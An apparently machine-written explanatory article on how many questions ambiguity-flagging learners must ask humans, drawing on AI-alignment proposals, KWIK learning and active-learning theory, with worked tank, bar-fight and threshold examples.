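# How many questions ambiguity-flagging learners must ask humans

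## What an ambiguity-flagging learner is, and how its questions are counted

An ambiguity-flagging learner is a machine-learning system that answers when its evidence settles a case and otherwise asks a human. Most classifiers instead fit one rule to their training examples and apply it to every new input, even when other rules that fit the examples equally well would give a different answer. AI safety researchers proposed ambiguity-flagging mainly for systems that learn human goals from examples, where a wrong guess could do a lot of damage. Whether the proposal is practical depends largely on the system's query burden, which is the number of questions it asks, or the share of inputs that trigger one, together with the human time they take.

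### The tank parable and the proposal

The usual illustration is a story about an army that trains a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network does very well on photographs held back from training, then fails on new ones. Someone notices that the photographers took all the tank pictures on a sunny day and all the empty-forest pictures on a cloudy day, so the network has learned to separate bright images from dim ones.

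This story is a parable and probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions, which differ on whether the tanks were in sun or under cloud and whether the other pictures showed empty woods or a different army's tanks. It traces the story's likely origin to a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at an AI conference in the 1960s. Real classifiers can have the same fault, though. The same page describes one that separated wolves from dogs by looking for snow, although its makers trained it badly on purpose to see whether people would notice the problem.

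In the parable, the data set fits at least two concepts, and nothing in it favours the one its makers had in mind. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) listed this technical problem as "Ambiguity Identification" in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They considered a system that learns human values from labelled outcomes. Suppose the training set marks many scenes of happy people as good and many scenes of suffering as bad. The simplest generalisation may be that human-shaped things displaying happy emotions are good, and a system that acted on it might build animatronic figures. They proposed that the system find the dimensions along which the training data give no information, then show its operators examples that resemble the training data but differ along one of those dimensions.

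Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, linked the tank parable to this proposal and worried that the system might ask mostly irrelevant questions. A few months later Yudkowsky (2015), in *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page on the wiki Arbital, defined an inductive ambiguity as a case where several fairly simple concepts fit the data and the learner has to find out which one the user intended. Under this definition, a case can be ambiguous even if one of the concepts is much simpler than the others.

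By 2016 the problem had moved from value learning to machine learning in general. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues made "inductive ambiguity identification" the first of eight research topics. They wanted methods that detect such ambiguities automatically, "querying the user only when necessary", and they had a demanding standard in mind, that a system make no significant mistakes after some initial period. They connected the problem to the existing mathematics of active learning, in which the learner selects which unlabelled inputs a human labels, and of KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which every prediction must be accurate and the learner may decline to predict only a bounded number of times. A MIRI researcher presented the agenda at a conference that year, in a talk published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*,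 and gave a technical treatment of only this problem.

### One small example

Suppose each photograph is described by n yes/no features, and the intended rule is a conjunction, which answers "yes" exactly when all the features it requires are present. If n = 3 and the features are tank, sun and trees, there are 2³ = 8 possible rules, because each rule either requires a feature or ignores it. They range from the rule that requires nothing, and so always answers "yes", to the rule that requires all three features. These eight rules make up the hypothesis class H, the set of candidate rules the learner considers.

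The version space is the part of H consistent with every answer received. At the start it holds all eight rules. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), the paper that introduced KWIK learning, gives the simplest procedure for using it. When an input arrives, the learner computes the output of every surviving rule. If they all agree, the learner gives that output. Otherwise, it outputs ⊥, meaning "I don't know", and receives the true label from a person. It then deletes every rule that gave a different label.

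Here are three photographs, on the assumption that the person wants the rule "tank" and nothing else:

| Photograph | Rules that give yes | Rules that give no | Output | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, sun, trees | All eight | None | Yes | All eight |
| No tank, cloud, trees | Always-yes; trees | The other six | ⊥ (the person answers no) | Tank; sun; tank+sun; tank+trees; sun+trees; tank+sun+trees |
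| Tank, cloud, trees | Tank; tank+trees | Sun; tank+sun; sun+trees; tank+sun+trees | ⊥ (the person answers yes) | Tank; tank+trees |

The learner asks no question about the sunlit tank, because it satisfies even the strictest rule. The empty wood under cloud eliminates the two rules that require neither tank nor sun, leaving six. The learner now has the same evidence as the network in the parable. Ordinary training would pick one of the six rules, quite possibly "sun". The tank under cloud is the photograph missing from the parable's training set, and a single answer about it eliminates every rule that requires sun. The learner can then correctly answer "no" on its own for a sunlit wood with no tank. A tank on open ground would still produce ⊥, since "tank" and "tank+trees" classify it differently.

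All of this requires the intended rule to be in H, which theorists call the realizable setting. Suppose instead that the person wants tanks that are hard to spot, meaning tanks among trees or under cloud. No conjunction of the three features expresses that. The person's answers to the three photographs stay the same, leaving "tank" and "tank+trees". The next photograph shows a tank in sunshine on open ground. The learner asks, the person answers no, and only "tank+trees" remains. The learner then sees a tank on open ground under cloud. The person would say yes, but the learner outputs "no" without asking, because no other rule remains to disagree with "tank+trees".

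With only one rule left, the learner will also never detect that the target lies outside H. Li and colleagues note that an empty version space would reveal this, but the learner receives labels only when it outputs ⊥, which it will never do again. Their definition requires the limit on ⊥ outputs to hold even when the intended rule is missing from H, but does not require accuracy in that case. A small question count is therefore no evidence that the setting was realizable.

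An agnostic analysis drops the assumption that H contains the right rule, known as realizability, and typically compares the learner with the best rule in H. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) takes this approach. It notes that earlier KWIK work could count mistakes directly because it assumed realizability, and it bounds regret instead, which is the learner's loss in excess of that of the best rule in H.

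The VC dimension measures how rich H is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the hypothesis class can label in every possible way. H can produce any pattern of yes and no on three photographs that each lack a different single feature, because the rule that requires exactly the features missing from the "no" photographs gives that pattern. Four photographs have 16 possible patterns and H has only eight rules, so the VC dimension here is 3. For conjunctions over n features, the VC dimension is always n, while the number of rules is 2ⁿ. Thirty features therefore give more than a billion rules but a VC dimension of 30.

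A list of surviving rules is only one way to represent ambiguity. Taylor and colleagues point out that a Bayesian classifier assigns a probability to each possibility. If one of its variables tracks whether light levels matter, the classifier will become uncertain about exactly the photographs whose label depends on that variable. It is hard to ensure that the classifier has the right variables. Taylor and colleagues also consider conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of labels containing the true one about 95% of the time, for example. A set with two labels works as a flag, but a 5% error rate is too high for settings where one error could do great harm.

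### Three ways to count the questions

Published results on query burden use at least three different counts, and a number from one can't be read as a number from another.

KWIK theory counts every ⊥ the learner ever outputs. The inputs may arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary, and every prediction the learner makes must be accurate, apart from a small permitted probability δ that the whole run fails. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) defines the count as the number of rounds on which the output is ⊥, and requires it to grow at most polynomially in the accuracy parameters and the dimension of H. The KWIK bound is the largest count possible on any sequence of inputs, so it is the number of interruptions an operator should expect in the worst case over the life of the system. Allowing arbitrary inputs covers the common situation in which the system's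 own behaviour changes what it sees next. Taylor and colleagues give the example of an enemy who learns about the tank detector and starts disguising tanks.

In the usual active learning setup, inputs come from a fixed probability distribution, and the learner chooses which ones a person should label. It stops once its error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of labels this takes is called the label complexity. This is the relevant figure for budgeting labelling before release if the system will later receive more inputs of the same kind and occasional mistakes are tolerable.

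These two counts differ in the tank example. Suppose that 49.5% of photographs show a sunlit tank among trees, 49.5% show an empty wood under cloud, and the remaining 1% show a tank under cloud among trees. One label, on an empty wood, cuts the version space to the six rules in the table, which agree on 99% of all photographs. A learner with a target of ε = 5% can therefore stop after one question and output any of the six, including "sun". A learner that must never guess wrong needs a second question, about the tank under cloud. The first learner asks one fewer question only because it can skip this case, which is the one the parable is about but is so rare here that it adds at most 1% to average error.

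The remaining count is the share of T inputs that lead to a query. Li and colleagues mention selective sampling, a family of methods that request labels at random with a changing probability and have limits on the expected number of mistakes and requests over a finite number of interactions. For deployed systems, the corresponding figure is the flag rate, the share of decisions the system refers to a human. This count matters for staffing because it affects how much of someone's day the system takes up. In the example above, a learner that never guesses asks two questions in a stream of 1,000 photographs, or 0.2%, assuming at least one clouded tank turns up.

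A learner that asks about a low or falling share of its inputs may still never stop asking. If its queries grow with the square root of the number of inputs, it asks 100 in the first 10,000 inputs and 1,000 in the first million. The share drops from 1% to 0.1% while the total keeps rising. A KWIK bound guarantees a limit on the total, but that limit may be far more questions than any person could answer.

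The counts can be partly related through the penalties for abstaining and for error. *Online Learning with Abstention* assigns a separate penalty to each, and notes that KWIK corresponds to an infinite penalty for error, provided the learner sees the true label on every round (in KWIK it does not). If the penalty for error is finite, some questions are not worth asking. Much of the disagreement between optimistic and pessimistic estimates of query burden comes from the different penalties the analyses assume.

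### Questions about a boundary and questions about which concept

All three counts treat a query as a request for one label. Yudkowsky doubted that this captures the original problem. In his version of the tank case, the system learns brightness first because it is a very simple concept. To locate the boundary precisely, it then shows the user random fields of pixels at intermediate brightness. The user has no idea what is going on and labels them "not tanks". The system learns from these correct answers that only quite sunny images count, which makes its concept more precise but still wrong.

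A learner that asks these boundary questions assumes it has the right general idea and asks where the line falls. The user needed to be asked which of several ideas the training pictures were meant to convey. A person given the same photographs might ask in words whether the point was tanks or weather, or might produce a new picture that distinguishes the two.

I don't want to overstate the distinction, and Yudkowsky says only that the two problems are not obviously the same.

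The clouded tank in the table was a which-concept question in the form of an ordinary label request. The learner could ask it because H contained both "tank" and "sun". Yudkowsky's system goes wrong because it considers only brightness rules, so no answer about pixel fields can lead it to "tank".

Even when H contains both concepts, the learner can ask many boundary questions before it asks one that separates the concepts. Suppose H contains 1,000 brightness thresholds and one tank rule, and the learner always asks the question that splits the surviving rules most evenly. Each answer about a grey rectangle rules out about half the remaining thresholds, so the learner asks roughly ten such questions before it reaches the one picture that separates brightness from tanks.

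Standard theory counts mainly boundary questions because it takes H as given and treats all its members as equally distinct, with two neighbouring thresholds as different from each other as a threshold is from a tank rule. The resulting counts depend on the size or dimension of H, which usually comes mostly from fine variations on a single idea.

One construction by Li and colleagues does count the two kinds of question separately, when answers are noise-free. Their union algorithm runs k KWIK learners side by side, each with its own hypothesis class, and discards a learner when it makes a wrong prediction. They prove that the algorithm outputs ⊥ at most as many times as the sum of the k separate bounds plus k − 1 (the formula printed in the paper has the sign of the last term reversed). With three candidate concepts that each take up to 100 questions to learn, the algorithm asks at most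 300 questions about boundaries and two about which concept is right.

By this count, choosing between concepts takes few questions once someone has listed them. One reader of Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* thought the listing might be manageable too, since a moderately sophisticated system could predict what a person would say about an odd image, and the hard part would be getting it to act on that prediction. Another replied that a system still using induction to learn what a "user" is, or what a user wants, can't assume it has already solved that problem. The union bound doesn't settle this disagreement, because it doesn't account for the difficulty of noticing that a concept belongs on the list.

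## Theory: learners that must never guess wrong

KWIK forbids wrong answers, whatever inputs the learner receives. A learner can meet this standard for some classes of rules by asking a few dozen questions, but other classes that look just as simple can take more questions than a person could answer in a lifetime.

### The protocol

Li and colleagues define KWIK learning as a repeated exchange between a learner and an environment. The environment is whatever produces the inputs, which could be an opponent who knows exactly how the learner works. A run goes like this:

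1. The learner and the environment both know the hypothesis class H, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ.
2. The environment picks the correct rule from H, as unfavourably for the learner as it likes, and keeps it hidden.
3. The environment picks an input, again as unfavourably as it likes.
4. The learner outputs a prediction or ⊥.
5. A prediction must lie within ε of the correct value. A single prediction outside that range makes the whole run a failure.
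6. After a ⊥, the learner observes the correct value or a noisy version of it. After a prediction, it observes nothing. The exchange then returns to step 3.

A learner qualifies if its runs fail with probability at most δ and it outputs ⊥ at most B(ε, δ) times, a limit called the KWIK bound. For yes/no rules with noise-free answers, ε hardly matters because a prediction is either right or wrong.

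A run has no fixed length, so the environment can go years before presenting a difficult input. The learner therefore can't assume that inputs it hasn't seen are rare enough to ignore.

The older mistake-bound model also lets inputs arrive in any order, but the learner must always answer, and its errors are counted. Any KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner with the same limit if it guesses wherever it would have output ⊥. The reverse doesn't hold, so *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* describes KWIK as a strict restriction of the mistake-bound model. For some ordinary classes, a KWIK learner must output ⊥ exponentially more times than a mistake-bound learner errs.

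### Memorization, enumeration and a bar fight

The simplest KWIK learner memorizes answers. When it sees an input for the first time, it outputs ⊥ and records the answer in a table. When the same input returns, it reads the answer from the table. It never asks about the same input twice, so it asks at most |X| questions, where |X| is the number of possible inputs. This bound doesn't depend on H, so it holds even for a rule with no pattern, as long as the answers are noise-free.

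In enumeration, the procedure from the tank example, the learner asks whenever the surviving rules disagree. Each answer contradicts at least one of those rules, which the learner then removes. The correct rule always survives, so the learner asks at most |H| − 1 questions. It also never errs, because it predicts only when all the surviving rules, including the correct one, agree.

Li and colleagues compare the two procedures using a bar with n regular patrons. One patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there to prevent it. The owner wants to predict from the list of people present whether a fight will break out, but doesn't know who the instigator and peacemaker are.

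With 20 patrons there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible groups, and memorization could require a question about every one. Because the owner knows how fights start, enumeration only has to consider the 20 × 19 = 380 ways to choose an instigator and a peacemaker, which takes at most 379 questions.

Even 379 is slightly too high. A group of k patrons leads to a fight under k(20 − k) of the 380 pairs, which is between 19 and 100 pairs unless the bar is empty or full. An answer of "no fight" for the first group therefore removes at least 19 pairs, and "fight" removes at least 280. At most 361 pairs remain after the first question, so the total number of questions can't exceed 361.

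An owner who can accept some wrong predictions does far better. If the learner always predicts what most surviving pairs imply, each mistake removes at least half of them, so the learner makes at most eight mistakes.

### Why some simple rules take a billion questions

In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum use singletons to show how large the KWIK count can get. A singleton rule answers "yes" to exactly one input and "no" to all others. If each input is a string of n bits, there are 2ⁿ such rules. Until the "yes" input appears, it could be any input the learner has not seen, so the learner must output ⊥ on each new one. In the worst case, it hears "no" 2ⁿ − 1 times before it can identify the remaining input as the "yes". A learner that may guess can answer "no" until the "yes" input appears and make only one mistake.

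With 30 bits, the cautious learner may need 1,073,741,823 answers. One person answering every second, day and night, would need 34 years.

Allowing the learner to fail with probability δ barely reduces the number of questions it must ask. Suppose the environment picks the "yes" input at random. A learner that guesses "no" on some share of the unseen inputs fails with probability equal to that share, so it can skip only a fraction δ of its questions. With δ = 5% and 30-bit inputs, it must still ask more than a billion questions.

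The two counts differ so much because only the cautious learner's count includes unsurprising answers. While all 2³⁰ singletons are possible, a "no" rules out only one of them and carries about a billionth of a bit of information, whereas a "yes" carries 30 bits and identifies the correct singleton. The guessing learner's count includes only errors, and its one error occurs when the answer is "yes". The cautious learner's count goes up by one with each "no".

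Guessing "no" here is almost always right, but it is wrong on the single "yes" input. If that is the input on which a system would do serious harm, the guessing learner makes the mistake that ambiguity-flagging was supposed to prevent.

Conjunctions, the class in the tank example, have the same problem. Li and colleagues say that a learner that guesses "no" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes on conjunctions of n yes/no features, whereas a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions. The true worst case is higher. If conjunctions may require features to be absent as well as present, a conjunction that specifies every feature is true of exactly one input. The class therefore contains all the singletons, so a KWIK learner needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 questions in the worst case.

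The number of questions can still grow exponentially when rules can only require features to be present, as in the tank example. Suppose the environment first shows a photograph with no tank, sun or trees, then the three photographs with one feature each, then the three with two. The person answers "no" every time. Each answer removes only the rule that requires exactly the features in the photograph, because earlier answers have already removed the rules that require fewer of them. The learner asks seven questions before only "tank+sun+trees" is left. With n features, the same ordering forces 2ⁿ − 1 questions.

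A learner that guesses "no" whenever the surviving rules disagree makes at most n mistakes on this class. It errs only when the right answer is "yes", and each error eliminates at least one feature that might have been necessary.

### When nothing beats |H| − 1

Sayedi and colleagues show that no learner can improve on the enumeration bound when every group of two or more rules in H has an input on which exactly one rule in the group disagrees with all the others.

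If the condition holds, the environment can always find such an input for the current version space. The learner has to output ⊥, because the odd one out might be correct. The environment then gives the majority's answer, which removes one rule, and it repeats this until one rule is left. The learner has asked |H| − 1 questions by then. (In Sayedi and colleagues' version of the protocol, the learner sees the right answer after predictions as well. With noise-free answers and no errors this makes no difference, since the surviving rules had already agreed on it.)

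Singletons and the tank example's conjunctions both meet the condition. Any group of these conjunctions includes a rule that requires as few features as any other, and a photograph with exactly those features satisfies no other rule in the group. The bar fight example fails the condition because every informative first question removes at least 19 pairs.

Sayedi and colleagues give the example of intervals that all start at zero, which amount to thresholds on a single number. This class of rules is about as simple as they come, and it includes the 1,000 brightness thresholds from the tank case. There, the learner needed about ten questions when it chose its own pictures. If the pictures instead arrive from dimmest to brightest and the answer is "no" each time, each answer rules out one threshold and the learner asks 999 questions.

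| Rules over 30 bits | VC dimension | Most mistakes by a good guesser | Most ⊥ outputs by a KWIK learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singletons | 1 | 1 | 2³⁰ − 1 |
| Conjunctions of required features | 30 | 30 | 2³⁰ − 1 |
| Thresholds on a 30-bit number | 1 | 30 | 2³⁰ − 1 |

The VC dimension doesn't predict the KWIK count, since singletons and thresholds can have high KWIK counts even though their VC dimension is 1, the lowest possible for a class with more than one rule. In 2008, Li and colleagues knew of no other dimension that did, and listed finding one as an open problem.

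### Rules that take few questions

The number of rules in a class doesn't determine how many questions a learner must ask either, because some infinite classes need very few. Li and colleagues' first example is an agent that repeatedly chooses among three routes through a network. Three known numbers describe each stretch of road, and the stretch's cost is a weighted sum of those numbers. The agent doesn't know the weights, which are 1, 2 and 0.

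On its first trip the agent takes the middle route. It learns that a stretch described by [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and that one described by [1, 0, 0] costs 1. Ordinary regression could fit these observations with weights of 1, 1 and 1. The agent would then estimate the routes' costs at 14, 13 and 14 and take the middle one forever, although the top route costs 12.

A KWIK learner works out which costs its observations determine. It can predict that a stretch described by [0, 1, 1] costs 2, because [0, 1, 1] is [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0] and the cost must be 3 − 1 whatever the weights are. It can't obtain [0, 0, 1] from the earlier observations in this way, so it outputs ⊥. The agent treats the unknown cost as zero for now, tries the top route and finds that it has the lowest cost.

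For weighted sums of d numbers, every ⊥ adds an observation that the learner couldn't have derived from the earlier ones. There can be at most d of these, so the KWIK bound is d. A weighted sum of 30 numbers takes at most 30 questions, whereas a conjunction of 30 features can take over a billion. This is because an exact number reduces the set of possible weights by one dimension, whatever the number is, while a "no" about a conjunction may remove only one rule.

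The same thing happens when the unknown is a point on a plane and each answer gives the exact distance to it from some location. The first answer places the point on a circle, the second usually leaves two candidates, and a third identifies the point if its location is off the line through the first two locations. The bound is three, or d + 1 in d dimensions. With two candidates left, the learner can still answer correctly for any location on that line, because both candidates are the same distance from that location.

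Large problems can also need few questions if they split into parts. Li and colleagues prove that if an input and its output consist of k separate components, with one learner for each, the total number of questions is at most the sum of the bounds for the k components. With ten components and 101 possible rules for each, there are about 10²⁰ combinations, but the learner asks at most 10 × 100 = 1,000 questions. This works because each answer covers all ten components. Someone also has to know the split in advance, and it is far from obvious what the components of human goals would be.

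### Noisy answers

People contradict themselves and each other, and the counts rise steeply once the theory allows for it. The simplest noisy case that Li and colleagues consider is a biased coin. There is one input, and each answer to it is "yes" with a fixed but unknown probability p. The learner must estimate p to within ε, so it outputs ⊥ until it has enough answers to average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average is likely to stray from the true value, gives a sufficient number:

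(1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ)

With ε = δ = 0.05, this is 738 questions about a single input. Improving accuracy by reducing ε to 0.01 raises the number to 18,445, while reducing δ to 0.0001 raises it only to 1,981.

Many systems won't need to know p this precisely. Suppose each answer is wrong at most 10% of the time and the learner only wants to know which answer is right. By the same inequality, a majority vote over ten answers is wrong less than 5% of the time. To make the whole bar-fight run reliable, the learner would need about 28 answers on each of up to 361 groups, or up to roughly 10,000 answers in all. These calculations assume that errors are independent. Asking the same person 28 times won't help much if that person misunderstands the question, so in practice the learner would need to ask a panel of people.

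A system needs many more answers when it faces many unrelated situations, each with its own unknown probability. Li and colleagues run a separate coin learner for each situation and divide δ among them. For 1,000 situations at ε = δ = 0.05, each coin learner needs 2,120 answers, for a total of 2.12 million.

Noise also increases the number of questions needed to choose between concepts. One disagreement is enough to eliminate one of two fully learned concepts when answers are exact, but when answers are noisy, a correct concept can fail to match a particular answer. Li and colleagues' noisy union algorithm therefore requests an answer whenever the two concepts' predicted probabilities differ by more than ε, and adds up each concept's squared errors on those inputs. After enough disagreements, it drops the concept with the larger total.

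Their proof allows (8/ε²) ln(3/δ) disagreements, which is 13,102 at ε = δ = 0.05. That figure is for two concepts whose predictions differ by barely more than five percentage points. If one concept predicts "yes" with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1, the same inequality requires only about 52. Separating "tank" from "sun" on a clouded tank is much closer to the second case.

The noisy union theorem also covers any finite class if each rule is treated as a separate class that needs no further learning. The bound then grows as (|H|/ε²) ln(|H|/δ). This is still roughly proportional to the number of rules, as in the noise-free case, but with an extra factor of 1/ε² from averaging and an extra logarithmic factor.

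For weighted sums, noise raises the bound from d to roughly d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. Li and colleagues credit this result to Strehl and Littman, whose algorithm fits the weights by least squares and predicts only when earlier observations are numerous enough, close enough to the new input and suitable for the estimate. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 10 million questions, compared with ten when the answers are exact. The formula is an upper limit that omits constants, so the true requirement could be much lower.

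*Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) reports a later algorithm that needs fewer observations and less computation than Strehl and Littman's. Later accounts disagree about the improvement, and it isn't clear how much of the d³ the new algorithm removes.

Numbers like these were tolerable because Li and colleagues designed KWIK mainly for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. There, ⊥ marks a part of the environment that the agent should explore, and the agent gets its answer by trying something. A simulated robot can take 10 million steps, but each ⊥ from an ambiguity-flagging learner takes up a person's time, so a polynomial bound doesn't by itself make the learner practical.

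### When the right rule may be missing

The results so far assume that H contains the correct rule, and Li and colleagues left the case where it doesn't as an open problem. For yes/no rules, even a very small departure from this assumption can force the learner to ask about every input. Suppose H contains a single rule over n bits, and the truth may differ from it on one unidentified input. As in the singleton problem, any input the learner hasn't asked about could be the exception, so a learner that must never err has to keep asking until it finds the exception. If there is none, it has to ask about all 2ⁿ inputs.

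In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) relaxed the model to allow nonzero approximation errors. They showed that an efficient learner of the environment still yields an efficient reinforcement-learning agent under the new definition. But they found that learning can be "substantially slower" than in the standard model, even on simple problems.

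Rules that output numbers can be approximately right. One way to allow for this is to assume that some rule in H stays within a distance D of the truth on every input, and to accept predictions that are off by a small multiple of D. The earlier bound for a finite class then still holds, as long as the answers are exact and the learner knows D.

The argument slightly modifies enumeration. The learner discards any rule that misses an answer by more than D. If all the surviving rules' outputs for a new input lie within 2D of each other, it predicts the midpoint, which can be off by at most 2D. Otherwise it asks. The highest and lowest outputs are then more than 2D apart, so the answer is more than D away from at least one of them, and the learner discards at least one rule. It still asks at most |H| − 1 questions, but its error can be larger.

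Weighted sums do much worse, because the class is infinite and its count of d depended on exact linearity. In a space with many dimensions, we can choose an enormous number of inputs of length 1 that are all nearly perpendicular to one another, with the dot product of any two between −0.2 and 0.2. A weighted sum whose weights match one of these inputs gives 1 on that input and between −0.2 and 0.2 on all the others.

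Now let the truth differ from a weighted sum by up to 0.2. The truth could then be 0 on every input in the collection, or it could be a spike, meaning a function that equals 1 on one input and 0 on the rest. A learner that has seen a million zeros still can't tell whether the next value will be 1. If its predictions must be within 0.4 of the truth, twice the approximation error, it can't predict a value in between, because no number is within 0.4 of both 0 and 1. It therefore has to ask about every input in the collection.

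The size of the collection grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If each coordinate is 1/√d or −1/√d at random, the chance that a given pair has a product outside the permitted range is at most 2e^(−d/50), so a suitable collection of about e^(d/100) inputs exists. This gives about 22,000 questions for d = 1,000 and about 485 million for d = 2,000. If the learner could assume exact linearity and noise-free answers, it would need 1,000 and 2,000. As with the yes/no exception, the learner must ask the larger number of questions even if the truth is perfectly linear, because it can't rule out the alternative.

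Taylor and colleagues judged in 2016 that efficient KWIK learners were known only for simple hypothesis classes. Several later proposals relax the requirements. Sayedi and colleagues allow a fixed number of mistakes, and *Online Learning with Abstention* mentions a 2016 analysis by Zhang and Chaudhuri in the same framework, but both still assume realizability. *Online Learning with Abstention* also gives its own regret bounds, which don't assume realizability but don't guarantee zero errors.

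No algorithm can avoid this trade-off for yes/no rules, because the argument from a single unidentified exception applies to every learner. If the inputs can be anything and the truth may lie even slightly outside H, a learner that never errs has to ask about essentially everything. A designer who wants fewer questions has to accept some errors or have good reason to assume something about the inputs or the form of the exceptions.

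## Theory: learners that choose their questions and accept a small error

An active learner chooses its own questions. It also avoids the two harshest KWIK conditions, because no adversary picks its inputs and it is allowed some errors. Learning a threshold on a 30-bit number then takes at most 30 questions, down from about a billion. For straight lines in a plane, however, a learner that chooses its questions can need almost as many as one that asks about random inputs.

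### Binary search, and one class in three settings

Suppose photographs have brightness values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the person wants "yes" for everything above some cut-off. A passive learner receives labels for photographs drawn at random. Only photographs near the cut-off help to locate it, and it takes about 1/ε draws to get one within ε of it. An active learner starts with a large pile of unlabelled photographs and asks about the one of middle brightness. The answer gives the labels for half the pile, and the learner repeats the step on the other half, so it needs only about log₂(1/ε) labels. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives this as the canonical example of what active learning can gain. The active learner needs seven labels instead of about 100 when ε is 1%, and 20 instead of about a million when ε is one in a million.

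The order in which inputs arrive matters even more than who chooses them. Take 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 thresholds over the whole numbers from 1 to 1,048,575, with noise-free answers and a learner that has to identify the right threshold without ever guessing. The counts below are simple arithmetic:

| Who picks the inputs | Questions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary | Up to 1,048,575 | Inputs arrive in ascending order, and each "no" removes one threshold |
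| Chance, with all inputs equally likely | At most about 29 on average | The t-th new input triggers a question with probability at most 2/t |
| The learner | 20 | Each answer removes half the remaining thresholds |

The middle figure is an upper limit on the expected number of questions. The learner asks only when a new input lies between the highest known "no" and the lowest known "yes". After the answer, that input is either the highest "no" or the lowest "yes" among the t inputs seen so far. Each of those t inputs was equally likely to arrive last, so each possibility has a probability of at most 1/t, and the chance of a question is at most 2/t. Adding up 2/t over all 1,048,575 inputs gives 28.9. This sum counts two questions for the first input, which can trigger only one, so the true limit is nearer 28. About half of these questions come in the first thousand inputs. After that, each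 new input has at most a 1 in 500 chance of triggering a question.

The adversary's ordering therefore accounts for almost all of the million questions, and letting the learner choose its questions eliminates only about nine more. If inputs reliably arrive in no particular order, a threshold learner that never guesses will still rarely need to ask. But a bad order can occur without an adversary. For example, photographs taken from before dawn until noon get steadily brighter, so the learner would ask about every one until it heard its first "yes".

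### Why some classes resist

No learner can do better than the 20 questions in the table's last row. A yes/no answer splits the candidate rules into two groups, and in the worst case the larger group remains, so identifying one of |H| rules takes at least log₂|H| answers. This bound applies to any yes/no question, including one asked in words.

If a small error is acceptable, the learner only has to separate rules that differ noticeably. A linear separator adds up weighted features and answers "yes" when the total passes a cut-off. With two features, the boundary is a straight line. With d features, roughly (1/ε)^d separators differ from each other by more than ε, and the logarithm of that number is d log(1/ε). Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2020), in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, credit Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis with a lower bound of this order for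 a broad family of input distributions that includes the bell curve. For d = 30 and ε = 1%, this gives about 200 questions, before constant factors.

Two hundred questions would be manageable, but the learner may have no question that splits the candidates evenly. Sanjoy Dasgupta's standard example, from the course lecture *Active Learning*, puts all the inputs on a circle, where a straight line can cut off any short arc. The circle is divided into just under 100 arcs, each holding slightly more than 1% of the inputs, and the intended rule answers either "yes" everywhere or "no" on exactly one arc. A "yes" in one arc rules out only the candidate that answers "no" there. To reach an error of 1% with 95% confidence, the learner has to check about 95% of the arcs. In general, it needs about 1/ε labels for an error of ε, which is as many as random labelling takes.

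This is the singleton problem with arcs in place of inputs. It takes 100 questions, rather than the billion needed for 30-bit singletons, only because the learner may ignore an arc that holds less than 1% of the inputs.

The example also relies on the learner asking only about inputs that actually occur. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, compare this with a learner that may invent inputs, and find that learning a straight line in a plane then takes only about log(1/ε) labels. Suppose a square is drawn around the circle. A line that slices an arc off the circle leaves at least one corner of the square on the same side as the arc, so asking about the four corners reveals the slice. The line crosses two edges of the square, and 11 steps of binary search on each edge locate it to within 1% of the circle. The total is 26 questions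 instead of nearly 100. This method doesn't work for intervals on a line, because a tiny interval can be anywhere and labels at distant points don't reveal it.

Invented inputs work better in geometric arguments than with human labellers. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006) point out in *Agnostic Active Learning* that hired humans have difficulty labelling synthetic examples. Yudkowsky's user had the same difficulty when asked whether grey fields of pixels were tanks.

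Even for an awkward class, the number of labels needed is limited, because the learner can always ask for labels on random examples. A rule with error above ε agrees with m such labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). Summing this bound over every rule in H shows that (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε labels are enough to eliminate every rule with error above ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For conjunctions of 30 features, with ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this is 2,379 labels. A learner that must never guess can need over a billion labels for the same class.

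### The disagreement coefficient and the star number

Thresholds and lines behave differently because they leave different numbers of inputs in dispute once the learner is nearly right. The disagreement coefficient, θ, measures this. For each r above ε, some rules in H differ from the correct rule on at most a share r of inputs. The share of inputs on which at least two of these rules disagree, divided by r, gives a ratio, and θ is the largest value of that ratio over all such r.

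If an ambiguity-flagging learner's surviving rules are all within r of the truth, it outputs ⊥ on at most a share θr of inputs. For thresholds, rules within r of the truth disagree only in a strip of width r on each side of the cut-off, so θ is at most 2. A learner whose surviving rules are all within 1% of the truth therefore flags at most 2% of inputs. On the circle, suppose the truth is "yes" everywhere. A rule that labels only a 1% arc "no" is within 1% of the truth, and such arcs together cover the whole circle. θ is then 100, and a learner that has narrowed H down to rules at most 1% wrong may still have to flag every new input.

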